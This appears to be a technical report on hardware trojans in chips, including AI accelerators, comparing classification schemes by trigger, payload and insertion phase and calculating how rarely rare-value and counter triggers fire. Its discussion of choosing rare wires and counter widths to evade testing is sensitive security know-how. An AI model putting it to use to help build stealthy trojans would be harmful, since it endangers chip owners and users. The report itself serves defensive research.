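# Hardware trojans classified by trigger, payload and point of insertion

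## What a hardware trojan is and how a chip is made

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It is named after the software trojan, a program that looks useful but contains something harmful. Hardware trojans became a research subject because most companies that sell chips no longer make them. These companies design part of the circuit, buy other parts ready-made and send the result to a factory that someone else owns, often abroad. The designers, the suppliers and the factory could each, in principle, change the chip. Researchers classify trojans by what activates them, what they do once active, and the stage of design or manufacture at which they enter.

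The definition of a hardware trojan has hardly changed in fifteen years. *Hardware Trojans* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2011), a literature review for Australia's defense research organization, defines one as a malicious, undesired and intentional modification of a circuit or design. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, adds that the change has to be stealthy. It also counts changes that remove or bypass logic, such as deleting a security check, which leaves nothing extra in the circuit to find.

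### Bugs, defects, counterfeits, firmware and implants

A trojan differs from a bug in being deliberate. The best-known processor bug is probably Intel's FDIV error, which made certain divisions wrong after the fourth significant digit. That error was an accident, but as Beaumont and colleagues point out, an attacker could reproduce it on purpose and make it appear only under chosen conditions. Both chips would then give the same wrong answers, and an engineer looking only at the arithmetic could not tell the trojan from the bug.

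A manufacturing defect, such as a broken wire, is also an accident, but it usually affects only some chips in a batch, whereas a trojan in the design is in every copy. Defects and trojans can also be hard to tell apart, because a factory could alter its process so that transistors pass their tests and then wear out within months or a few years, which would look accidental to the chip's owner. Beaumont and colleagues include such changes among hardware trojans.

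A counterfeit is a part with a false origin, such as a copy or an old chip with a new label. Counterfeiting is a separate problem from trojans, since a counterfeit's circuit may be harmless. But a counterfeit may also carry a trojan. Sisejkovic and colleagues consider, among other scenarios, a distributor who swaps genuine devices for infected ones.

Firmware is the code that runs on the small processors inside a chip. A manufacturer can replace bad firmware with an update, but a trojan in the silicon stays for as long as the chip is in use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a "secure boot" that lets Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do much of the world's AI computing, run only firmware signed by Nvidia. Secure boot doesn't protect against tampered silicon, because the circuit that checks the signature is itself silicon. Reconfigurable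 chips are a borderline case. A configuration file sets their wiring, so Beaumont and colleagues treat a malicious change to that file as a hardware trojan.

An implant is an extra component on a circuit board whose chips are as designed. Sisejkovic and colleagues leave the board out of their study but include an antenna hidden inside a chip's package, so in practice the package is the boundary between a trojan and an implant.

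### Trigger and payload

An encryption chip takes in readable data (plaintext), runs it through an encryption block and outputs ciphertext. Someone could place a multiplexer in front of the chip's output. A multiplexer is a small switch that passes on one of two inputs, depending on the value of a third wire, the select line. Here, one input carries the ciphertext and the other carries the plaintext, over a wire that bypasses the encryption block. The chip works as it should while the select line stays at 0, but outputs the plaintext when the line goes to 1.

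The multiplexer and its bypass wire do the harm here, so they are the payload, and whatever drives the select line is the trigger. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) still uses nearly the same circuit as a model, with an AND gate that monitors several input wires and switches a multiplexer that leaks sensitive data. With *n* input wires, the gate can fire on only one of 2ⁿ combinations.

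The trigger and the payload can be chosen separately. The select line could instead go to 1 after a certain number of clock cycles, after a particular series of inputs, at a certain sensor reading or on a radio signal, all triggers that Sisejkovic and colleagues list. It could also stay at 1 permanently, which would make the trojan always-on, but then the chip would never encrypt anything and its owner would soon notice. An always-on trojan therefore needs a less noticeable payload. The AND gate could also drive something other than a leak, such as a circuit that halts the chip. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads into those that change what the chip does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance, though other schemes divide them differently.

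These parts are all ordinary. Chips contain enormous numbers of multiplexers, nearly all of them legitimate, and trojans are no different as circuits from other hardware. An engineer who found the extra multiplexer would have to know its purpose to tell that it was part of a trojan.

### From specification to finished board

Chipmakers turn a written description into a physical object through a series of translations, most of them done by software. The encryption chip's multiplexer, for example, looks different at every step.

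A chip starts as a specification, a document held by the company that owns the design. It sets out what the chip should do and its requirements for power, area and speed. There is no circuit to tamper with yet, but Beaumont and colleagues note that a trojan could be as simple as a changed paragraph. For an encryption chip, the change might be a sentence that provides for a "diagnostic mode" with unencrypted output.

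Engineers then write the design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), in languages such as Verilog or VHDL. RTL code specifies which values the chip stores and what logic connects them. Some teams write in a higher-level language and use a program to generate the RTL. In RTL, the multiplexer would be about one line of readable text. Much of the outside material also enters the design at this stage, because few companies write all of their own code. They buy finished blocks, known as third-party IP (for "intellectual property"), and connect them to their own. A block that arrives as RTL code is called "soft" IP, and the buyer can read it.

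Next, a synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that must match the process of the factory that will build the chip. The multiplexer is now one cell among perhaps millions. Vendors also sell blocks as netlists ("firm" IP), which are much harder for a person to follow than code. A trojan can also enter through the library. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) covers trojans inside a compromised standard cell, which would appear in the netlist as an ordinary gate. Some companies run the synthesis themselves, while others send their RTL to an external design house, which then has full access to the design.

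The design house or the owner then places every gate on the chip and routes the wires between them. It also lays out the network that carries the clock signal and usually adds test circuitry that lets engineers read the chip's internal state later. The tools come mostly from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and a corrupted tool could change a design without its user doing anything wrong. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, in which the multiplexer is a handful of shapes. "Hard" IP comes as finished pieces of layout.

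The layout goes to the foundry. There, or at a separate mask house, technicians turn it into masks, the patterned plates that print each layer onto a silicon wafer. The foundry gets no RTL code and no explanation of what the chip is for, but it has the complete geometry, and software can recover the netlist from it. A malicious employee could alter the layout before production, or change the doping of existing transistors, which adds no shapes to the layout.

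After fabrication, technicians probe the chips on the wafer, cut the wafer into separate dies, package them and test them again. The foundry often does the packaging. Nobody can now add logic to the chip in the way a designer or foundry could, but an attacker can still tamper with the package and its pins or swap the chip for another. An assembly company then mounts the chip on a board with other components, and the product goes to a distributor or to another manufacturer, who may sell it under a different brand.

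AI chips also pass through several companies. Google announced TPU 8t, its current chip for training AI models, in April 2026. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026), Google reportedly designed the chip with an outside firm, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC apparently makes at least the dies that do the computing.

### Why ordinary tests miss trojans

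Chip makers test whether a chip does what the specification says and whether something broke in manufacture. To find manufacturing faults, a program goes through the netlist, takes one possible natural fault at a time (such as a wire stuck at 0 or two wires touching), and computes an input that would expose it. The tester applies these inputs to every chip and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

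If the foundry added the multiplexer to the encryption chip, it is not in the netlist, so the program never produced an input to exercise it. The chip outputs correct ciphertext and passes, possibly with every fault on the list covered. The result is arguably worse if the multiplexer was added earlier, in the RTL, because the program then generates its tests and expected outputs from a netlist that already contains the trojan. Even if a test switched the multiplexer on, the chip would still pass, because the plaintext at the output would match the expected output. Only a comparison with the original specification could expose the trojan, and only if somebody tried the right input.

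Testing every input is infeasible for all but tiny circuits. Beaumont and colleagues consider a standard research circuit, a simple arithmetic unit of 451 gates. Even if a trojan can monitor at most four points in it and alter only one, they report about 10⁹ possible triggers and 10¹¹ possible trojans. The first figure follows from the roughly 1.7 billion ways to pick four gates out of 451. A modern processor has billions of gates. An attacker can also choose where to put the trojan, and *TrojanLoC* notes that trojans often sit in small modules whose signals seldom change, where simulation and testing are weakest.

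Some payloads never change the chip's output values. If the trojan sends data out by radio, a tester who compares those values will see nothing unusual, no matter how many inputs he tries.

The remaining option is physical measurement, which can in theory reveal a trojan because extra circuitry draws some power and can slow down the signals it touches. But two chips from the same design, even from the same wafer, differ slightly in speed and power. The maker has to set limits wide enough for healthy chips to pass despite this process variation, and the effect of one multiplexer is too small to distinguish from it. Attackers can be expected to aim for effects this small, and *CITADEL* (2026) describes trojans as often designed for minimal impact on power, area and performance. Beaumont and colleagues report an experimental design that leaks an encryption key through small shifts in the strength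 or frequency of a wireless signal, all within the range that the specification allows for process variation.

Ordinary testing can still catch some trojans, and it would find the always-on version of the multiplexer within minutes. The trojans that could plausibly reach a customer are therefore those that have a rare trigger, have a payload that is hard to detect, or were written into the reference itself.

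### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run neural networks, which mostly multiply large matrices. Google's accelerators, the TPUs, have a simple structure. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. The main part of the core is a grid of identical cells, 128 by 128 in most generations. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the sum that arrives from the cell above and passes the result down. A grid of that size has 16,384 multipliers, and a chip can have several grids. The logic that controls them is small by comparison. In one generation, a single control unit directs four grids and some 2,000 other arithmetic units.

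A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored in high-bandwidth memory beside the core. They move into a much smaller memory on the chip and then into the grid. In one recent chip, the TPU v5p, the high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Links to neighboring chips carry about 100 gigabytes a second in each direction of the network, and the connection to the host computer, through which outside data arrives, typically carries around 15 gigabytes a second. Up to 8,960 of these chips work together in one pod. GPUs are laid out differently but have the same basic components.

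Accelerators also contain processors that handle security and do no AI work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how this works in Nvidia's H100. One processor starts early and checks the firmware's signatures. Another negotiates a shared secret with the host, from which both sides derive the keys that protect the data between them. The third, which Nvidia calls SEC2, has sole access to the device identity key, which the manufacturer burns permanently into fuses on the chip. The GPU signs a report with keys that trace back to such identities to prove to a remote customer that it is genuine. Some of this is inference, since Nvidia documents little of it, and an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents name different processors for the same job.

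All this serves confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data hidden from whoever operates the data center. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, it encrypts the connection to the host and the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a GPU releases its session keys only after the identity check succeeds. Inside the GPU, the data has to be in plaintext for the chip to compute with it. An accelerator in this mode therefore resembles the encryption chip with the multiplexer, since both have plaintext on one side of an encryption block and ciphertext on the other.

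The chip's purpose also matters. Training means running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its weights after each step, for weeks or months and on thousands of chips at once. Inference means using the finished weights to answer requests, where users notice every delay. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* names latency as the new consideration for inference, along with different demands on memory. Google now builds a separate chip for each task, though both chips can do either. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat describes the training chip, TPU 8t, as working in groups of up to 9,600, and the inference chip, TPU 8i, as having three times as much on-chip memory. A wrong multiplication during inference can spoil the answer in progress but leaves the stored weights unchanged, whereas one during training can introduce an error into the weights that every later copy of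 the model inherits.

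## The classification schemes and where they disagree

Researchers began to classify hardware trojans in 2008, mostly to compare methods of detecting them, and have proposed several schemes since. The multiplexer in the encryption chip is a useful test case for all of these schemes. Suppose someone at the foundry has added it to the layout, in a gap between existing cells. An AND gate monitors eight of the chip's internal wires and sets the multiplexer's select line to 1 when all eight are at 1.

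### Physical form, activation and action

Xiaoxiao Wang, Mohammad Tehranipoor and Jim Plusquellic published the first detailed scheme in 2008. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar write in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* that the scheme lets researchers test their detection methods against different types of trojan. At the time, the industry had no metric for how well such methods worked.

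The scheme classifies trojans by physical form, activation and action. A trojan is "functional" if the attacker added or deleted transistors or gates, and "parametric" if the attacker only modified existing circuitry, for example by thinning a wire. The scheme also considers how many components the trojan has, whether they are clustered or scattered across the chip, and whether the attacker had to redo the layout to fit them. These details affect how easily a defender could find the trojan. For example, a redone layout can change the timing and power draw of the whole chip, which makes detection easier.

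A trojan can be activated externally, through an antenna or a sensor, or internally. An internally activated trojan is either always on or triggered by a condition, which can be a logic state, an input pattern, a counter value or a sensor reading. The scheme has three kinds of action. A trojan can modify the chip's function by adding, removing or bypassing logic, modify its specification (properties such as delay), or transmit information to the attacker.

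### Trigger and payload

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar also mention an earlier, simpler division into trigger and payload, which Wolff, Chakraborty, Bhunia and colleagues developed in 2008 and 2009. In the version that Sisejkovic and colleagues describe, a trigger is digital if it depends on logic values and analog if it depends on a physical quantity such as temperature, voltage or device aging. Digital triggers are combinational if they depend only on current values, and sequential if they depend on earlier states, as a counter does. Payloads are digital if they change signals or memory contents and analog if they change power or delay. Information leakage and denial of service, two of the most discussed payloads, are placed in a category called "other".

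Later work has kept more of the trigger half of the scheme than of the other half. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of it for a program that counts the ways a foundry could fit a given trojan into a given layout. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin) divides trojans into combinational, sequential and analog, and discusses detection methods according to which types they can find.

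Jain and colleagues admit that the boundaries between these types are not sharp. For example, one analog trigger uses a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and the trigger fires once the voltage passes a threshold. The charge also leaks away, so the wire has to switch often. The trigger is roughly a counter without memory cells, and Jain and colleagues note that one can model an analog trojan as a special kind of sequential trojan.

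To build test trojans systematically, Alkabani and Koushanfar split a trojan into three parts instead of two: a trigger, a storage element and a driver that carries out the action (as summarized by Tehranipoor and Koushanfar). The storage element is a useful addition. If the trojan in the encryption chip had one, the multiplexer's select line could stay at 1 after the eight wires had coincided once, and all later traffic would leave the chip unencrypted. The trojan would then have memory even though its trigger would still be combinational.

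### The five attributes of Karri and colleagues, and the Trust-Hub version

In 2010 Ramesh Karri and colleagues, Tehranipoor among them, objected that the existing schemes assumed that trojans enter only at the foundry. They proposed a scheme with five attributes:

- Insertion phase: specification, design, fabrication, testing, or assembly and packaging.
- Abstraction level: system, development environment (the design software), RTL, gate, transistor or physical.
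- Activation: always on; triggered internally, by time or by a physical condition; or triggered externally, by a user's input or by another component.
- Effect: changed function, degraded performance, leaked information or denial of service.
- Location: processor, memory, input and output, power supply or clock grid.

They hoped that defenders would develop countermeasures for each class, along with test circuits for comparing them. Those test circuits are now on Trust-Hub, a website for hardware security researchers. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* keeps the five attributes, replaces the transistor level with a layout level and adds a sixth attribute, physical characteristics, taken from Wang and colleagues. Sisejkovic and colleagues say that the scheme guided the compilation of the collection, the largest available online. The categories have therefore influenced which trojans researchers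 test their tools on.

### Class 1 and class 2

Sisejkovic and colleagues object that the lists of features in these schemes keep growing and are partly speculation about what trojans might look like, and that a trojan's class does not indicate how to protect a chip against it. They prefer to classify trojans only by whether the attacker has to reverse-engineer the design, which means working out what a circuit does from a description such as its netlist or layout. Sisejkovic and Leupers had set out this division in a book on logic locking. A trojan is class 1 if either its trigger or its payload requires reverse engineering, and class 2 otherwise.

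Their example of class 1 is a change to a processor's instruction decoder that halts the processor when a particular sequence of instructions arrives. The attacker has to know the instruction set, find the decoder and have some idea of where the processor will be used, such as in a radar system. Their example of class 2 is an XOR gate on a randomly chosen wire, which inverts the wire's value whenever a selection bit is 1. Anyone could add this gate to any design, but the attacker couldn't predict the damage, and the gate might be easy to detect or never do anything.

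This division leads to advice for designers, who can deter class 1 trojans by making the design harder to understand. One way is logic locking, in which the designer adds gates so that the chip works properly only with a secret key. An attacker can insert class 2 trojans even when the design is hard to understand, but they will probably do less harm.

Locked chips also expose a weakness in the division between class 1 and class 2. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, in *Integrity at Every Link*, call class 2 trojans "most likely low-impact". Yet they report that an attacker could make a design-independent trojan that leaks a locked chip's key once the owner has activated the chip. That trojan is class 2 by their criterion, but it would defeat the main protection against class 1 trojans.

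Another problem is that the class depends on the attacker as well as the circuit. An attacker at the foundry has to reverse-engineer the layout to find the wire that carries the plaintext, so the multiplexer is class 1. The engineer who wrote the encryption block already knows which wire that is, so a literal reading of the criterion puts her identical multiplexer in class 2, although she would have complete control over it. Sisejkovic and colleagues treat the owner of the design as trusted, which avoids part of the problem, but they also consider rogue employees.

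Their complaint about the older schemes is also too harsh. *Hardware Trojan*, a set of lecture slides by Tehranipoor (2021), has a table that matches the classes of Wang and colleagues to detection methods. Measuring a chip's power draw gives high confidence of finding functional trojans, because extra gates consume power. Measuring delay works better for parametric trojans, because a thinned wire slows its signal. It also works better when the trojan's parts are scattered across the chip.

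The type of trigger can also affect whether a trojan is detected. Jain and colleagues describe a method for detecting sequential trojans that relies on the chip's test circuitry, which links the legitimate memory cells into a chain. An attacker at the foundry would leave the trojan's memory cells out of this chain, since adding them would make the chip fail its tests. Researchers shone an infrared laser through the back of a chip to map all its memory cells, then picked out the ones that did not respond to a test pattern. This method would miss a purely combinational trojan, which has no memory cells.

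Most of the table is useful only if a defender first makes an assumption about the insertion phase. Tehranipoor notes that measurements of power and delay require a "golden" chip, one known to be free of trojans, for comparison. If the trojan was already in the RTL code, no golden chip exists. The scheme of Wang and colleagues has no category for insertion phase, but the longer lists of Karri and colleagues and Trust-Hub do.

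### Coverage and resolution

Karri and colleagues set two tests for a classification scheme. Every trojan should have a class (coverage), and two trojans should be in different classes if their capabilities, or the countermeasures they call for, differ significantly (resolution). The multiplexer alone reveals problems with both.

| Scheme | Class of the multiplexer | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Functional, small, compact, layout unchanged; internal trigger with a logic condition; transmits information or modifies function | Insertion phase, location by function |
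| Wolff and colleagues | Digital, combinational trigger; "digital" or "other" payload | Insertion phase, location, size |
| Karri and colleagues | Fabrication phase; physical level; internal trigger of no listed kind; leaks information; in the output | Size, effect on the layout |
| Trust-Hub | As for Karri and colleagues, plus functional, small, compact, layout unchanged | How rarely the trigger fires |
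| Sisejkovic and colleagues | Class 1 | Everything except the need for reverse engineering |

The newer schemes have no category that clearly fits a standard trigger, an AND gate that monitors eight internal wires. Karri and colleagues divide internal triggers into time and physical conditions, and the AND gate is neither. Their closest category is "user input", since outside data ultimately determines most internal values, but the eight wires could all take their triggering values at once without anyone having sent anything unusual. Trust-Hub has the same gap. The older scheme by Wang and colleagues handles this trigger better because it has a category for logic conditions.

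Coverage also depends on what counts as a trojan. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) defines a trojan as malicious extra circuitry, which excludes the deletion of a security check, a change that Sisejkovic and colleagues count as a trojan. Trippel and colleagues accept that a foundry could remove or replace parts of a circuit, but they analyze only additions because they know of no trojan made by removal or replacement that is both stealthy and controllable. They also regard changes to transistor doping as close to replacing parts, while such changes would be parametric in the scheme of Wang and colleagues.

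The bigger problem is that a scheme can have many classes and still group very different trojans together. The scheme of Karri and colleagues has 5 phases, 6 levels, 5 kinds of activation, 4 effects and 5 locations, which gives 3,000 possible combinations, and the 56 trojans they sorted occupied 17 of them. Yet it puts a trigger made from a two-input AND gate in the same class as one made from a twenty-input AND gate. If the wires take random values, the first fires about once in four tries and the second about once in a million, so a tester would find the first almost immediately.

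Haider and colleagues similarly consider the existing schemes too basic to establish which trojans a detection tool can find. The history of two such tools, VeriTrust and FANCI, supports this view. They detected all the trojans in the Trust-Hub collection, but other researchers then designed trojans that evaded both. Users of the tools could not have foreseen this possibility from the categories for trigger or effect.

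Haider and colleagues propose four numerical measures of stealth, such as the number of wires that carry the trigger signal. They also separate trojans that leak through the chip's ordinary outputs from those that use side channels. The category "leaks information" covers both, but a tester who compares outputs with expected values can catch only the first kind. They have a separate class for trojans in circuits whose correct output nobody can predict, such as a true random number generator, because the tester has no expected value to compare with the output.

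These finer distinctions are useful, but Haider and colleagues' four measures apply only to trojans with a digital trigger and a digital payload. They don't cover always-on trojans or those that use side channels.

### Overlapping effects and privilege escalation

The multiplexer leaks information by changing the chip's function so that it sends plaintext instead of ciphertext. This also harms the intended recipient, who gets garbage when he tries to decrypt the plaintext. A single multiplexer therefore arguably has three of the four effects that Karri and colleagues list. The schemes also differ on the trojan in the instruction decoder, because Karri and colleagues class halting the processor as denial of service, while Wang and colleagues treat disabling a chip as one way of modifying its function.

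Overlap does little harm as long as a trojan can have more than one label, and Tehranipoor and Koushanfar accept that some trojans are hybrids. It matters more when somebody counts trojans by effect, because the totals depend on who assigned the labels. A sensible rule is to label each trojan by what the attacker gains, which in the multiplexer's case is the plaintext.

Privilege escalation has no category of its own in any of the schemes. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a processor that King and colleagues modified so that an intruder could get full administrator rights without a credentials check or a log entry. Under Karri and colleagues' scheme, this counts as a changed function, as would a faulty adder.

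Privilege escalation is different enough to need its own category. The scheme does give the trojan a class, but that class is too broad to separate it from a faulty adder. A faulty adder spoils the sums that pass through it, and a tester could find it by checking arithmetic. Checking arithmetic would never reveal the extra administrator rights, and the harm they do depends on the software that the intruder runs afterwards. King and colleagues also used their processor for a service that steals passwords, which is leakage.

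### Insertion phase and abstraction level

These two attributes overlap. For example, the foundry never receives the RTL code, so nobody there can alter it. Many of the 3,000 combinations are impossible for similar reasons.

The phase in which a trojan was inserted narrows down who could have inserted it, while the abstraction level indicates which description of the chip an investigator should examine. In the design phase alone, an attacker could change the RTL code, the netlist or the layout. A malicious change to the layout could come from an outside design house or from the foundry. Neither the phase nor the level identifies the culprit, since the design phase includes suppliers of third-party IP, employees and the makers of design software.

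Two of the listed insertion phases are also questionable. "Testing" is hardly an insertion phase, because Trust-Hub describes an attacker who manipulates the tests to hide an existing trojan. For assembly, Trust-Hub's example is an unshielded connection between chips that are themselves trustworthy. If the package is the boundary between a trojan and an implant, this example would be an implant.

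### What "always on" means

Trust-Hub's always-on trojans start working as soon as the chip has power. Wang and colleagues use the term more broadly. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar explain that Wang's category includes trojans that consist of altered geometry, such as a path that the attacker has made more likely to fail. If the attacker chooses a path that the chip rarely uses, the flaw is there from the first day but could take months to cause an error.

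Tests quickly catch an always-on multiplexer, but they can easily miss a weakened path that the chip rarely uses. To expose that path, a tester would have to produce the unusual signal values that activate it, as with a rare-value trigger. It makes more sense to group such a path with rare-value triggers and to keep "always-on" for trojans that are in effect whenever the chip is powered.

### Four triggers and four payloads

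Much of this detail is unnecessary for judging which trojans are feasible. A trojan's trigger largely determines whether testing will find it, and its payload determines why an attacker would want it. The rest of this report therefore sorts trojans into a grid of four triggers and four payloads, and treats the insertion phase separately. The examples in the grid are hypothetical.

| Trigger | Leakage | Denial of service | Degradation | Privilege escalation |
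|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | A faint radio signal carries the key | The chip never works, so tests catch it | A thinned wire wears out early | The processor never enforces one access check |
| Rare-value | Eight wires coincide and plaintext comes out | Unusual signal values halt the chip | Certain rare numbers give a wrong product | Unusual register values lift an access check |
| Counter-based | Plaintext comes out after a set number of cycles | The chip stops after a set number of cycles | The chip slows down after a year | Access checks lapse after a set number of cycles |
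| External | A radio signal switches off encryption | A chosen message shuts the chip down | A chosen input spoils the result | A program supplies a chosen value and gains administrator rights |

The rows overlap because an attacker can often cause rare values by choosing the input. A trojan belongs in the external row if the attacker means to trigger it by sending something, regardless of its circuit design. The multiplexer is a rare-value trojan if it waits for the eight wires to coincide by chance, and an external one if the attacker sends data that makes them coincide. The decoder trojan of Sisejkovic and colleagues is external when the attacker supplies the instructions. The counter-based row also includes other sequential triggers, such as those that wait for a series of internal events.

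Triggers that depend on a physical condition have no row of their own, and the existing schemes disagree about where they belong. Karri and colleagues count temperature as internal, while Wang and colleagues put sensors in both the external and internal categories. This report classifies these triggers by the source of the condition. A trigger is external if the attacker heats the chip or changes its supply voltage from outside. If the chip's own workload heats it past a threshold, the sensor reading is an internal signal with a rare value, so the trigger goes in the rare-value row. A trigger that responds to aging works like a slow clock, so it belongs with the counters.

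This report counts silently wrong results as degradation. That stretches the term, because Karri and colleagues use "degraded performance" for properties such as power and delay and would call a wrong result a changed function. The report groups them because a chip that slows down and one that makes occasional errors both keep running, with output worth less than the owner believes. However, the owner can measure a slowdown but may not notice a wrong result.

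## How each kind of trigger works and how rarely it fires

A trigger has to stay inactive during testing but fire later, when the chip is in use. These aims conflict because a trigger that fires easily may expose the trojan to a tester, while one that fires too rarely may never set off its payload. A trigger's design determines its size and its chance of firing, so mathematics and simulation can establish how severe the conflict is for each kind of trigger.

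### Always-on trojans

A trojan without a trigger needs less circuitry, but the attacker can't control when its payload acts. Because the trojan is always on, its traces, such as a faint radio signal or slightly higher power draw, are present throughout testing.

Always-on trojans are trivial to detect in tests if their payloads change the chip's outputs. Others could run throughout testing and still pass, such as the wireless key leak that Beaumont and colleagues report. *Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2021) therefore makes too strong a claim when it calls always-on trojans trivial to detect in tests.

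### Rare-value triggers

The eight-wire AND gate in the encryption chip is a typical rare-value trigger. An attacker can make it fire less often by adding wires or by choosing wires that are seldom at 1. Each extra wire takes only about one more small gate. If all the wires are equally likely to be at 1, each one added reduces the chance of firing by a constant factor.

The chip's ordinary work determines when such a trigger fires, unless the attacker can influence the wires from outside. While the trigger is dormant, its gates draw almost no power, because wires with rare values seldom change. The clearest sign of the trigger is the AND gate's output, which stays at 0 throughout testing. A program that records every wire in a simulation can pick out the ones that never change, although many harmless wires also stay constant in a short simulation.

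Attackers would have many wires to choose from that rarely change value. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (2017), Shakya, He and colleagues calculated the chance of each wire changing value in an Ethernet controller with 102,669 internal wires. They assumed that every input and memory cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance was below 1 in 100 for 7,003 wires and below 1 in 10,000 for 99. There are about 170 billion ways to choose eight wires from those 99 alone.

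### The activation formula and correlated signals

Suppose a trigger fires when *n* signals all take their required values, and signal *i* has its required value with probability pᵢ. The first signal is right in a fraction p₁ of all cycles. If the second signal is independent of the first, it is right in a fraction p₂ of those cycles, so both are right in a fraction p₁ × p₂. Continuing in this way gives:

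P(activation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten signals with a probability of 10⁻³ each therefore give 10⁻³⁰.

This result depends heavily on the signals being independent. In general, each factor after the first should be the probability that its signal has its trigger value *given* that all the earlier signals have theirs. If the ten signals were all copies of one signal, they would all match with probability 10⁻³, and the formula's answer would be too low by a factor of 10²⁷.

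Correlation can also make a combination impossible. One wire in a chip usually feeds several gates, and their outputs often meet again further on. *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a small circuit in which one signal forces another to 0 whenever the first is at 1. The product formula gives a positive chance of finding both at 1, but the true chance is zero. The paper also shows that an attacker can force such a combination by disturbing the chip's timing from outside. A trigger of this kind would never fire in tests under normal operating conditions, but someone with access to the chip could still fire it.

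Researchers who create test trojans must allow for these correlations. Shakya and colleagues choose rare wires at random, then use test software to confirm that at least one input fires the trigger, because otherwise some of their trojans could never fire.

Defenders can use the correlations too. *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023) describes TARMAC, a method that checks every pair of rare signals to see whether any input can set both at once. TARMAC then looks for groups in which every pair is compatible and, as *TroLL* (2023) explains, generates tests for a random sample of them. A single test can then cover many possible triggers. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rare signals. The 99 rarest wires in the Ethernet controller form 4,851 pairs, while the 7,003 wires in the larger group form about 24.5 million.

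The individual probabilities are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on what the chip is doing. A wire in a processor's division circuit may rarely change value during one program but change often during another. *COVERT* (2026), a method for finding trojans in off-the-shelf chips, therefore estimates rarity by simulating a range of realistic programs.

Simulation can estimate a trigger probability of 10⁻³ fairly well, but it can't confirm one of 10⁻³⁰, because the trigger would fire about once in 10³⁰ cycles. A probability that small has to be calculated, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions used in the calculation.

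### Waiting times for one chip and for a fleet

A probability is easier to judge as a waiting time. If a trigger has an independent probability p of firing in each clock cycle, the average wait on a 1 GHz chip (a billion cycles a second) is 1 / (p × 10⁹) seconds. Shakya and colleagues give activation probabilities for three trojans from the Trust-Hub collection. The waiting times in the table are calculated here from those probabilities and do not come from their paper.

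| Trigger | Probability per trial | Average wait, one chip | Average wait, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS232-T1700 (serial port) | 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 milliseconds | 63 nanoseconds |
| RS232-T1200 (serial port) | 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | 12 seconds | 0.12 milliseconds |
| EthernetMAC10GE-T710 (Ethernet controller) | 6.43 × 10⁻²³ | 490,000 years | 5 years |
| Ten independent signals at 10⁻³ | 10⁻³⁰ | 32 trillion years | 320 million years |

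Assuming one trial per cycle is a simplification, especially for the second trojan, whose sequential trigger depends on more than one cycle. Real serial ports also receive data far more slowly than this.

The Ethernet trojan monitors only 16 bits, so its stealth comes mostly from the choice of wires. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the trigger would fire about once in 65,536 trials, or every 66 microseconds. The published probability implies that each bit has its required value only about 4% of the time on average, if the bits are independent.

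Trippel and colleagues estimate that a typical simulation of a design runs for millions of cycles. A million random trials would have about a 15% chance of firing the first trojan and less than a 0.01% chance of firing the second. A finished chip runs much faster than a simulation, and one second of random inputs at 1 GHz would almost certainly fire the first trojan and have about an 8% chance of firing the second. The Ethernet trojan would go undetected in any test of a single chip.

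A trojan is more likely to be exposed by an accidental firing in a large fleet. If 100,000 chips all carry the trojan and process different data, they provide 100,000 trials per cycle, and the average wait for the first firing falls from 490,000 years for one chip to about five years for the fleet.

However, the figure overstates the risk. Chips that process the same data repeat the same trials, so they add no new ones. The trojan in one chip out of 100,000 might also fire for a single cycle and cause one unexplained error, which the operator would have little reason to blame on a trojan. A payload that permanently halted the chip would be more noticeable, but the operator might still just replace the chip.

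A 1 GHz chip runs for about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ cycles in five years, so a trigger with a probability far below 10⁻¹⁷ per cycle will probably never fire by chance on any particular chip. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ is useful to an attacker only if they have some way to produce the required values.

### Counters

A counter-based trigger, or time bomb, doesn't depend on chance. In the simplest version, it adds 1 to a stored number in every clock cycle and fires when the number reaches a set value. It needs one memory cell per bit of the number, plus logic to add and compare.

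Each extra bit in the counter doubles the longest possible wait. An n-bit counter takes 2^n clock cycles to run through all its values, so at 1 GHz a 32-bit counter takes 4.3 seconds, a 56-bit counter about 2.3 years and a 64-bit counter about 585 years. Going from 32 to 56 bits takes only 24 more memory cells, but it turns a trojan that a short test would expose into one that would outlast any practical test.

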